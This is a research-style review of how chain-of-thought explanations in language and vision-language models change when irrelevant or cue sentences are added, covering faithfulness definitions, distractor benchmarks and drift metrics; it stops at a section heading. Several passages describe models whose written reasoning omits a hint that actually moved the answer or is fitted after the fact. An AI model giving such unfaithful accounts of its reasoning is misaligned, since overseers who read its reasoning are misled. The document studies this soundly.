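# Measuring how chain-of-thought explanations change under distraction in language and multimodal models

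## What are a faithful explanation and a distraction?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. On questions that take several steps, a model often does better if it writes out the steps before answering. Those written steps are its chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, elicited chains of thought by putting eight worked examples, each with its intermediate steps, before the question. With this method, Google's PaLM model set a record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They also described a chain of thought as an "interpretable window" into the model's behavior that suggests how it might have reached an answer, but they noted that fully characterizing the computations behind an answer remained an open question. Much of the later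 research addresses that question.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how the field moved from prompting to training with rewards, which produced reasoning models. These models write a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer, without being asked to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1. An early version, R1-Zero, attempted each training question 16 times, and simple rules scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning sat between the proper tags. No rule checked what the reasoning contained, so the reward did not depend on whether the trace accurately described how the model got its answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the traces grew longer and included more re-checking. They also mixed English and Chinese, so for the finished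 R1 the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, and it can also write a chain of thought about a picture. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) lists multimodal science questions among the uses of the technique. In all these settings, the model gives the reader an answer and a rationale, which is any text it presents as the reasons for its answer.

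The following problem contains a distraction. "Anna buys 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 5. Her sister is 9 years old. How many pens are left?" The answer is 24 − 5 = 19, and the sister's age is irrelevant. A distracted model may subtract the 9 instead of the 5 and answer 15. The problem as written is the distracted prompt, and removing the sentence about the sister gives the clean prompt. Comparing the model's answers to the two prompts shows whether the result changed. Comparing the two chains of thought is an attempt to find out whether the written steps report what produced the result, which is harder to establish.

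### Faithful, plausible and correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. The generator learns to sound like a person giving reasons, but nothing ties its output to the decision it is meant to explain. They also imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with the reasons supplied, and assumes those are the real reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation, because the judge would distrust a clumsy one.

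A test of faithfulness must not rely on human raters or on the correct answers. A person who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A wrong answer also has causes, which an explanation can report accurately or inaccurately. In the pens problem, "24 − 9 = 15" gives the wrong answer but may be a faithful account of what the model did. The correct "24 − 5 = 19" may be unfaithful if the model had seen the problem in training and simply retrieved the 19.

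Measurements support the distinction between faithfulness and correctness. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the traces of 12 open reasoning models, then checked whether each model's text was consistent and whether its reasoning or answer responded to the insertion. By that standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. With controls for model and task, accuracy was only weakly linked to faithfulness, and the link was not statistically significant. The standard is a proxy based only on text, and most of the failures were inconsistencies, such as reasoning that supports one answer before a final line that gives another. The result is still decent evidence against using a benchmark score as a stand-in for faithfulness.

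Some papers use "faithful" differently. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts reasoning as faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion, which is closer to correctness. Yee and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in the chains of thought of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Sometimes a model identified the error and fixed it. Other times it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, which they call an unfaithful recovery. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition would make this silent recovery suspect too, since the right answer did not follow from the wrong number in the written reasoning. The two usages differ on "24 − 9 = 15", which is an invalid argument but possibly an exact report of the model's reasoning.

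Readable reasoning steps may not be a report of how the model reached its answer. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) distinguish the reasoning tokens, which the model takes in as input for its next computation, from the reasoning text, which is what a person gets by reading those tokens as English. They compare the model to someone in a room with a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word between resets. The person needs the board to carry everything forward, but much of the work never reaches it, and the words may be a private shorthand. This is an argument about what is possible, and it does not show that current models use such codes. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give an example where the wording does not reveal what a sentence does. One model's trace for a geometry problem contains two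 sentences that begin in nearly the same way, each raising the possibility of an error, and a reader could not tell from the wording alone which one affected the outcome. The researchers restarted the model many times from each point in the trace and found that the earlier sentence left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the later one raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation would be strictly faithful, because an explanation approximates a process and loses information. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and this report does the same. There is no settled way to measure that degree. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which Young ran three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases and got faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

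### Distractors and cues

A distractor is material that a tester adds to a prompt or image that does not change the correct answer and is not needed to find it. The sister's age is an example. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a large set of arithmetic problems with distractors by adding one sentence to each. One problem asks for Jessica's present age, and the added sentence compares her age twenty years ago with that of somebody's father. They checked by hand that the additions did not change the solutions. This check matters because a small wording error can turn a distractor into a different problem. If the sister *takes* 9 pens, for example, the answer is 10. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) makes the same distinction. It groups distraction with rephrasing and typos as changes that preserve the answer,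 and puts added premises that contradict the problem and leave it with no solution in a separate category.

A cue is added material that points to a particular answer without being a good reason for it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) put a sentence before a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor favors a certain option. They picked that option at random from those the model had not chosen. They also presented the cue as metadata or as black squares beside an option. To use a cue in the pens problem, we would remove the sister and add that a professor thinks the answer is 15.

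Both kinds of addition can produce the answer 15, but a faithful rationale would look different in each case. If the sister's age had no effect, a faithful rationale doesn't need to mention her, though one that mentions and dismisses her may also be faithful. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distractors more similar to the question went with longer reasoning and lower accuracy, which suggests that the models were checking the extra material for relevance. A sentence such as "the sister's age does not matter" could then be an accurate record of that check. If the age did change the answer, a faithful rationale shows where it entered the calculation. Including "24 − 9" is enough, even if the rationale doesn't label the 9 a distraction.

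In the professor example, if the suggestion produced the 15, the same line of arithmetic would hide the real reason for the answer. A faithful explanation would have to mention the suggestion, and a later section covers how often models' rationales do. Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a cue doesn't always make a rationale unfaithful. A few sentences of English have to compress a computation spread over an entire network, so a missing cue may only mean that the explanation is incomplete. They also warn that a rationale may mention a cue at the end, when comparing it with a finished answer, even though the cue played no part in reaching that answer. Their first point is fair, but it applies less to a distractor in an arithmetic problem, where misusing the 9 is a step in the calculation and the written calculation is wrong without it.

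### Four possible outcomes

Comparing a model's responses to the clean and distracted prompts shows whether its answer changed and whether its rationale changed. An assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found beneath much of the earlier work connects these observations to faithfulness: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If so, explanations should be similar for similar decisions and different for different ones. They noted that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since a single counterexample is enough to disprove it, while no number of supporting cases can prove it.

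| Answer | Rationale | In the pens problem | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 19 and "24 − 5" both times | The distractor had no effect | Both texts may omit the same real cause |
| Kept | Changed | 19 both times, with new wording or a wrong step | Rewording, or an answer that did not rest on the text | Whether the change touched the argument |
| Changed | Kept | 19 becomes 15, with "24 − 5" both times | Something outside the text moved the answer | Whether chance alone did it |
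| Changed | Changed | 19 becomes 15, and "24 − 5" becomes "24 − 9" | The rationale may report the error faithfully | Whether the text led to the answer or was fitted to it |

The strongest warning that an explanation is unfaithful is an answer that changes while the rationale stays the same. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) opens with an example in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer to the hinted one, while the chain of thought stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. The hint affected the answer without passing through the written reasoning. In arithmetic, a reader can catch this because a derivation that reaches 19 contradicts a final answer of 15. It is harder to catch in factual questions, where the rationale is often loose enough to fit either answer.

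*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight models on factual questions while showing them a document that contradicted the truth. Each model answered under two framings, once after it had already given its own answer and once with an instruction to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 pairs, the same model gave opposite answers under the two framings, but its rationales were almost as similar (0.784 on a similarity scale) as when its answers agreed (0.817). For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same facts about the astronomer Tsutomu Seki both times, including his comet and his guitar teaching, but reached opposite conclusions about whether he was a politician. GPT-4o was the exception, as its reasoning changed noticeably when its answer did, though it had only 12 pairs.

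The result is striking, but the scores show only that the facts recited in the rationales barely changed between the two framings. The document is itself a cue and was present under both framings, so neither prompt was free of cues. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" before comparing the rationales, and those phrases are where a rationale would honestly credit the document.

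Similarity scores can also miss important changes. "24 − 5 = 19" and "24 − 9 = 15" differ in only two characters, so a crude measure of overlap would classify the rationale as unchanged even though the one step that matters has changed.

The opposite error is possible when the answer stays the same but the rationale changes. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) points out that a large change in meaning need not affect an argument, as when a text changes bacon from a meat to a vegetable but the answer does not depend on it. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) tested smaller reasoning models with several kinds of altered prompt and found reasonable accuracy but low consistency of meaning, roughly 0.3 to 0.37. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much two runs of the same prompt differ, since models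 usually pick their words with some randomness.

Sometimes, though, a distraction does break the rationale. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, inserted stray tokens into a problem about three children with 9, 5 and 2 balloons. A small DeepSeek model still gave the correct answer, 16, but its explanation counted an extra 2 and reached 18. Their setup made the model answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation could not have produced the answer. The finding applies to justifications written after the answer, and much less to reasoning written before it, where an error in one step will often carry through to the result.

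When the rationale and the answer change together, as in "24 − 9 = 15", the rationale is most likely to be a faithful report of a mistake. But the model may have arrived at 15 before writing any reasoning, then produced a subtraction to match. Jia and colleagues stress that transcripts alone can't show whether a model used its chain of thought. A tester has to alter the text and see whether the answer changes with it.

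Le and colleagues caution that even when nothing changes, a model can give a consistent explanation and still have taken a different internal path to the answer. The added material may also have been too weak to test anything. When they used a language model to grade altered reasoning steps from earlier experiments, it rated more than half in every dataset as too slight to be expected to change an answer. A model that ignores the age of Anna's sister has passed a test only if the sentence about her could have misled it.

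## How can irrelevant text be added so that every reasoning step can be checked?

GSM-IC, the first large set of arithmetic problems with distracting text, varies how tempting the added sentence is. Shi and colleagues built its 58,052 problems from 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could already solve, 60 of which take only two steps. They used templates to add one sentence to each problem, varying whether the sentence kept to the topic, whether it mentioned someone connected with a character in the problem (Jeanne's neighbor) or someone unrelated (Ada), and whether its number was within a factor of ten of a number already there.

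Shi and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. Micro accuracy is the share of all distracted problems that a method gets right. Macro accuracy is the share of the original 100 problems for which it gets every distracted version right. Of the problems that OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3.5 models solved with a basic prompt and no added sentence, at most 18% were also solved in every distracted version. This figure is low partly because one wrong answer counts as failure on the whole problem. A method that gets each of 40 versions right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 right only 45% of the time. When the researchers sampled 20 solutions per problem, at least one was correct for 99.7% of the problems. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information also improved accuracy.

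In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote irrelevant clauses that seem to belong in the calculation, which makes them harder to set aside than a sentence about a neighbor's bus ride. They called the dataset GSM-NoOp because the clauses require no operation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

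GPT-4o solved 94.9% of the problems without the extra clause and 63.1% with it. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%, and even o1-preview, the strongest model in the comparison, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Unlike the clause about kiwis, a few of the added clauses could be read as relevant. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful reader could take the question to be about the loaves and muffins left after the donation.

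Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, give a narrower explanation. They rebuilt GSM-NoOp, which its creators never released, and added controls. Llama 3.3 70B, writing out its steps, solved 95.0% of the clean problems. Accuracy was 94.1% with a neutral clause without digits, 89.8% with a neutral clause containing the distractor's number, and 78.0% with the tempting clause. The extra length therefore had almost no effect, the irrelevant number lowered accuracy somewhat, and the suggestion that the number mattered lowered it most.

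Qu and Gomes then looked for where in the model the error arose. A language model processes text in layers, and this one has 80. They ran a problem with a distractor that the model got wrong and, at a chosen layer, replaced its internal values for the problem text with those from the neutral version, which it got right. Doing this before layer 22 almost fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Their other experiments indicate that the model chooses its operations between those layers, before it fills in the numbers. If that is right, the "88 − 5" in the kiwi solutions is probably an accurate report of the model's mistaken plan. In at least 720 of about 1,100 wrong solutions, the chain of thought used a number that appears only in the distractor.

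Better models have since become hard to distract this way. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, added irrelevant but plausible sentences to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and weighted accuracy by how much each addition changed the text. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.97, compared with 0.98 on clean problems, and the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did not drop. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.89 to 0.68. But o4-mini and Gemini returned only a final answer, so we can't tell from their scores how the added sentences affected their reasoning.

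### Building the problem from its solution

In GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp, models solve the problems in free prose, and no program can reliably decide whether a sentence of prose is a correct step. Checking the steps therefore requires human readers or the similarity scores covered in the next section. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating the solution first and then writing a problem to match it. Their benchmark is GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context).

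Each problem begins as a graph in which every point is a quantity, and an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first. The arrows never form a loop, so no quantity depends on itself. A program sorts the quantities so that each comes after those it depends on, and this fixes the solution path, the chain of quantities that leads to the answer. The program then adds distractor quantities. These may depend on quantities on the path, but nothing on the path may depend on them. This guarantees that the answer stays the same, so nobody has to check each addition by hand the way Shi and colleagues did. Finally, the program turns each quantity's rule into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

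One of the paper's short math problems is to find the number of meat markets on the Arts Campus. All arithmetic is modulo 5, so only the remainder after division by 5 counts, and 16 becomes 1.

| Quantity | Rule given in the problem | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, T&T Supermarkets on the Arts Campus | equals 3 | 3 | Solution path |
| *b*, Zion Markets in the Science Park | 1 more than *a* | 4 | Solution path |
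| *c*, meat markets on the Arts Campus | 4 times *b* | 16, so 1 | Solution path, the answer |
| *d*, seafood supermarkets on the Arts Campus | sum of *a*, *b* and *c* | 8, so 3 | Distractor |
| *e*, T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus | equals 4 | 4 | Distractor |

Deleting *d* and *e* gives the clean prompt, and *c* is still 1. The tester can independently lengthen the path and add distracting quantities like *d* and *e*. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) applies a similar design to chains of logical rules, with distractor rules that have no logical connection to the target chain.

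A program then reads the model's written solution and gives it three scores, each 1 or 0. Step accuracy is 1 only if every equation is arithmetically correct and uses only quantities that the solution has already defined. Path accuracy is 1 only if the solution includes every quantity it needs and no others, even if the arithmetic is wrong. Final-answer accuracy is 1 if the last number is correct. Here is how four possible solutions to the market problem would score.

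| Written solution (modulo 5) | Step | Path | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 3, *b* = 3 + 1 = 4, *c* = 4 × 4 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* = 3, *b* = 3 + 1 = 4, *c* = 4 × 4 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *a* = 3, *e* = 4, *b* = 3 + 1 = 4, *c* = 4 × 4 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *a* = 3, *e* = 4, *c* = 4 × *e* = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By the written definition, the solutions in the last two rows should pass on step accuracy, since their arithmetic is correct. They are marked zero because Yang and colleagues also describe path accuracy as the looser of the two scores, and where they report both, it is never the lower one. So in practice, a solution that leaves the path seems to fail both.

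### What distractors did to the steps

Yang and colleagues tested xAI's Grok-3-Beta, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, and three of Meta's Llama models, with 70, 8 and 1 billion parameters. The prompt contained an explanation of the modulo-5 arithmetic, five solved problems in the required format, and a background passage listing which quantities could depend on which. The problems had 2 to 5 reasoning steps and 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination.

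All six models got worse as distractors were added. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so its margin of error is up to ten points either way, which is too small to explain drops of 24 points. However, the comparison starts at one distractor rather than zero, and fifteen extra sentences also make the prompt much longer. Qu and Gomes found that length did little harm, but they added only one clause.

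An all-or-nothing score also magnifies small changes. If the five steps succeed or fail independently, a score of 43% corresponds to getting each step right 84% of the time, and 19% corresponds to 72%. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives a per-step fall from 76% to 46%. These are still real declines, though the first is much smaller than the drop from 43% to 19% in the overall score. The models date from 2024 and 2025, well behind today's best, and Yang and colleagues left reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 to later work.

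They report that the error rate *E* grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors *m* (*E* ∝ *m*^δ), and that the exponent δ is larger for longer problems. For Grok-3-Beta, δ was about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five, so doubling the number of distractors would multiply the error by 1.08 in the short problems and by 1.40 in the long ones. The second exponent doesn't fit the step accuracies above, where Grok's error at five steps rose from 57% to 81%. That rise gives an exponent of about 0.13, whereas 0.49 would take the error from 57% to more than 200%. The fit may describe a different score or only part of the range. The general pattern, that distractors do more damage in longer problems, is safer to rely on than the exponents.

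Training on distracted problems helped a great deal, at least for Llama 3.2 1B, the one small model trained. After training on 30,000 clean problems of up to 15 steps, its step accuracy was 82.0% on clean problems of that length but 35.9% on distracted ones. Training on heavily distracted problems instead raised accuracy on distracted problems to 78.0% and left accuracy on clean problems at 82.3%. Training with light distraction worked less well and lowered accuracy on clean problems to 67.3%. On distracted problems of 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in training, the best version reached only 18.6%. Distraction mostly caused errors in choosing which quantities to use. The model trained on clean problems had the right path in 41.3% of distracted problems, so arithmetic alone accounted for only about five percentage points of its failures.

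A model can stay on the right path without identifying which steps are necessary, though. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on iGSM, the synthetic benchmark from which GSM-DC takes its sentence templates. Questions in iGSM always ask for the last quantity in the graph, so a model that simply computes to the end appears to select only the steps it needs. When they asked about an earlier quantity instead, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems of 20 operations, and most of those steps led toward the old target. GSM-DC is less vulnerable to this shortcut. In the market problem, *d* depends on *c*, so a model that computed everything to the end would leave the path.

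### Right answers with wrong steps

All three scores fell as distractors increased, but Yang and colleagues found that final-answer accuracy stayed relatively high. Models often reached the right number through written steps that failed the check.

Yang and colleagues attribute the high answer accuracy to the prompted format. Their program requires solutions in a strict layout, which the models learn from the five examples. This would explain why the program seldom fails to find an answer, but not why the answer is correct when the steps leading to it are incorrect.

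Some of the gap is luck, because only five answers are possible and a blind guess is right 20% of the time. If GPT-4.1 produced a fully correct solution in 2% of cases and guessed at random in the rest, it would get about 22% of the answers right. Grok-3-Beta, with fully correct solutions in 19% of cases, would get about 35%.

Harmless detours account for some more. The third solution in the table above writes down *e* but never uses it, and still loses the path score. The instructions to the models did not forbid writing down an irrelevant quantity, and a model that does so without using it has arguably done nothing wrong.

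A wrong step can also leave the result unchanged. The fourth solution uses *e* where it should use *b*, but both equal 4. Such coincidences are common because there are only five possible values. Another occurs in a solution that Yang and colleagues print as an example of wrong reasoning, taken from the training data for a model that scores partial solutions. The solution subtracts the wrong quantity, but that quantity and the right one both equal 2, so it still reaches 1, the right answer to the printed problem. Their checker instead flags an earlier quantity as unnecessary, even though the printed problem can't be solved without it. One example can't show how often the checker raises false alarms, but it is a reason not to treat every failed score as a failure of reasoning.

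Puduppully and colleagues measured how much these explanations account for, in a setting where luck plays a smaller part. They used arithmetic modulo 23 and trained their models only on correct solutions with no unnecessary steps, for problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid solution. At 23 operations, well beyond the training range, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376).

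| Why the solution failed the check | Cases out of 750 |
|---|---|
| The program could not parse it | 352 |
| A wrong input had, or led to, the same value as the right one | 234 |
| A wrong value later met a multiplication by zero | 119 |
| A wrong value reached the answer and matched by chance | 20 |
| Other | 25 |

The objection to strict scoring is therefore partly right, because almost half of the gap is text that the program could not read, and most of the rest is mistakes that did not change the result. But even after excluding the unreadable solutions, about 20% of the remaining correct answers had invalid steps. Nearly all of those had no arithmetic errors or undefined symbols, so a reader would have to compare each line with the problem to notice anything wrong.

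An invalid solution, such as "24 − 9 = 15" in the pens problem, may still be faithful. Puduppully and colleagues say they measured whether the steps are valid, not whether the steps record the computation behind the answer. Cases where the written equations lead to one number and the model gives another are more revealing about faithfulness, but GSM-DC's three scores don't separate them from detours and coincidences. A tester could find these mismatches by running the written equations and comparing the result with the stated answer.

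Models can probably answer problems this short without using their written reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model to give only the answer, and it solved 98% of five-operation problems but only 25% of those with 15 operations. They trained another on solutions copied from unrelated problems. It learned to write solutions unrelated to the question, yet still solved 82% of problems within the training range. These models were trained on a huge number of such problems, while GPT-4.1 saw five examples in a prompt, so the results show that a model can do this but not that any did in GSM-DC. Still, the six models were given problems of only two to five steps, where written reasoning is least necessary.

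Distractors mislead models even when they are worded naturally. This matters because sentences such as "The number of each Science Park's Zion Market equals..." do not read like a school textbook, and the odd phrasing might itself confuse a model. *DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) added naturally worded distractors to Bangla word problems: a quantity belonging to another person, a second property of the same object, or an event that somebody planned and then cancelled. A native speaker checked each problem. Ordinary models lost up to 41 points of accuracy, and two small Qwen 3 reasoning models lost 14 to 20. These scores cover only final answers, so they do not show whether right answers with wrong steps are as common in natural prose. In the kiwi solutions, the written steps contained the mistake and the final answer was also wrong.

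Al Nazi and colleagues also had a model write its reasoning as a graph instead of prose, labeling each quantity as relevant or as a distractor. A program then calculated the answer from only the relevant part, so the answer always followed from the written steps. After training in this format, Google's Gemma 3 12B still lost 12 to 14 points when they added distractors, but a reader could find each resulting error in the graph. The graph does not record why the model labeled a quantity as relevant.

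## How is the change in an explanation scored?

Researchers have no standard score for how much a distraction changes an explanation. Most papers define their own, and the term "explanation drift" has more than one meaning. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) uses it for changes in feature-importance scores, which estimate how much each word of an input contributed to a model's decision. Dhayalkar computed these scores for text classifiers after each pass through the training data, and defined drift as one minus the correlation between successive word rankings. This compares versions of a model on the same input and doesn't involve written explanations. In a distraction test, drift is the measured difference between the rationales that one model writes for two versions of a prompt.

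Three rationales for the pens problem are enough to compare the main scores. On the clean prompt, the model writes "4 times 6 is 24. 24 minus 5 is 19." On the distracted prompt, a model that mistakenly subtracts the sister's age writes "4 times 6 is 24. 24 minus 9 is 15." A model that doesn't use her age but words its rationale differently writes "She starts with 24 pens and keeps 19 after giving away 5." A useful score should be high for the wrong rationale and low for the paraphrase.

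### Word overlap

Jaccard similarity treats each rationale as the set of different words and numbers in it. If *A* is the set for the clean rationale and *B* the set for the distracted one, then

drift = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

where the top of the fraction counts the items in both sets and the bottom counts the items in either. The clean and wrong rationales have eight items each and share six of them (4, times, 6, is, 24, minus). Ten items appear in either, so the drift is 1 − 6/10 = 0.40. The paraphrase has twelve items and shares only 24, 5 and 19 with the clean rationale, out of seventeen in all, so its drift is 1 − 3/17, or about 0.82. The harmless rewording scores twice as high as the mistake that changed the answer.

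Comparing only the numbers ranks the two correctly, with the wrong rationale scoring 0.57 and the paraphrase 0.40. The paraphrase still scores fairly high because it leaves out the 4 and the 6. This method doesn't help with reasoning that contains no numbers.

Low word overlap is therefore weak evidence of changed reasoning, which matters for interpreting the low similarity scores in *Catch Me If You Can*. *Catch Me If You Can* tested one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on questions about dates and periods, and compared its rationales before and after altering the questions in five ways. Jaccard similarity was 0.337 both for adding a distractor and for only rephrasing the question. It stayed between 0.327 and 0.337 across all five alterations, and the separate score for similarity of meaning also varied little.

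If distractors had disturbed the reasoning more than rephrasing did, the two similarity scores should differ. Perhaps every alteration disturbed it equally, but more likely the low scores mostly reflect ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers did not report and the next section discusses. The rationales' agreement with an annotated reference path fell only from 0.416 to 0.409 when the distractor was added, which also suggests that the distractor did little to disturb the reasoning.

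The study is also poor evidence that answers stay accurate while reasoning gets worse. Its abstract reports an accuracy above 70%, but in its robustness results only 1.1% of answers to the unaltered questions match the reference exactly. Exact matching is strict, and the higher figure may come from a looser measure. The overall robustness score of about 0.73 is not good evidence either, because 60% of its weight depends only on two match rates not falling. A model that matched nothing before or after the change would get 0.6 from that part alone, regardless of its rationales.

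### Distance between sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, after training that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. If *u* and *v* are the embeddings of two rationales, the usual score is cosine distance:

drift = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

It is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The paraphrase should count as a smaller change here than under Jaccard, since "keeps 19 after giving away 5" means almost the same as "24 minus 5 is 19".

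The wrong rationale is harder for an embedding to detect because it differs from the clean one only in its numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions, each with two candidate answers that differ only in a number. One question asks who owns over 15% of a company, and the candidate answers give Alice a stake of 20% or 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. MiniLM and MPNet, two of the smaller models, scored 50.6% and 51.5% on the basic version. This task requires comparing 20 with 15, while catching the error about the pens only requires registering that 19 and 15 differ. The result therefore doesn't prove that an embedding would miss that error, but it is a good reason to test for this before trusting the score on arithmetic.

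Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, applied cosine distance to rationales for computer code, where running the program gives a separate check on whether the solution changed. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, and made up to ten successive edits to each. Some edits deleted a tenth of the remaining words. Others swapped a word for its opposite ("max" for "min") or an ordinary term for an obscure one ("characters" for "phonemes"). In some runs they also replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral placeholder. All these edits delete or replace part of the task, so they are not pure distractors like the sister's age, and some change what a correct program would do.

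Ismailov and Asanova then measured how far each rationale had moved from the first one. Masking the function name, before any jargon was added, brought the median distance to about 0.24. By the tenth substitution, the upper quartile had reached about 0.35. They say a rationale sounds noticeably different to a reader at a distance of about 0.30, but they report no test with readers. More than half of the rationales that drifted by 0.30 or more still came with a program that passed the original tests. They conclude that large drift is "narrative noise" and not a sign that the model has taken in the new requirement.

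That conclusion is partly right, because a rationale can change a lot while the program keeps doing the same job. But about half of all programs passed in the runs with jargon and a masked name, so programs whose rationales had high drift seem to have passed about as often as the others. Drift therefore did little to predict whether a program would pass or fail.

The 0.24 also needs careful interpretation, because its baseline of 0 is the distance of the first rationale from itself. The models sampled their words with some randomness, so a second run on the unchanged problem would also have produced a rationale that differed from the first. Some of the distance may come from rationales repeating new words in the prompt, which increases the distance by itself. In one printed example, the model restates the task as being about "characters (morphemes)" and then solves the original problem. The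 same will happen when a distractor adds a sister to the story and the rationale mentions her.

### Entailment between claims

An entailment model reads two sentences and estimates the probability that the second must be true if the first is. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose comparing rationales claim by claim. Writing *p*(*c* ⇒ *c*′) for the probability that claim *c* entails claim *c*′, they define the distance between two claims as

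*d*(*c*, *c*′) = 1 − ½ [*p*(*c* ⇒ *c*′) + *p*(*c*′ ⇒ *c*)]

The method pairs the claims of two rationales in order to minimize the total distance, keeping the claims in sequence, and adds 1 for each unpaired claim. The drift is this total divided by the number of claims in the longer rationale. Shukla and colleagues prefer this to cosine distance because embeddings can put contradictory claims close together. Their paper proposes the method with a preregistered plan for testing it, and has no results yet.

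Arithmetic steps need to be restated as claims about the problem before they are scored. "24 minus 5 is 19" and "24 minus 9 is 15" are both true, so they don't contradict each other, but "Anna has 19 pens left" and "Anna has 15 pens left" do. A perfect entailment model would then give the wrong rationale a distance of 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, for a drift of 0.50. The paraphrase's second claim fully matches the clean rationale, but its first matches in only one direction, because having four boxes of six pens entails having 24 pens but not the reverse. The distances are therefore 0.5 and 0, for a drift of 0.25.

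So entailment corrects Jaccard's ranking. However, it does not distinguish a contradiction from a change of subject, because the formula gives a distance of 1 whenever neither claim entails the other.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, compare only the concluding claim of each rationale. Their system draws eight answers to a medical question and, if all eight agree, checks whether the reasons agree too. For each pair of rationales, it computes the probability that each conclusion entails the other and takes the smaller of the two, so that the conclusions have to support each other. It then averages over all pairs. They don't compare full rationales because these were too long for their entailment model and shared so much vocabulary that similarity of topic hid disagreements in logic.

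On one set of medical exam questions, 13.4% of the initially unanimous answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues combined the entailment score with a test of whether the answers survived opposing evidence, and had the system decline questions that scored badly. The system answered a little over half of the questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. The paper's main results don't show how much of the improvement came from the entailment score. Comparing conclusions adds nothing for the pens problem, because "15 are left" only repeats the changed answer. The comparison is more useful when the answer stays the same but the reason for it may have changed.

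### Judges that label each step

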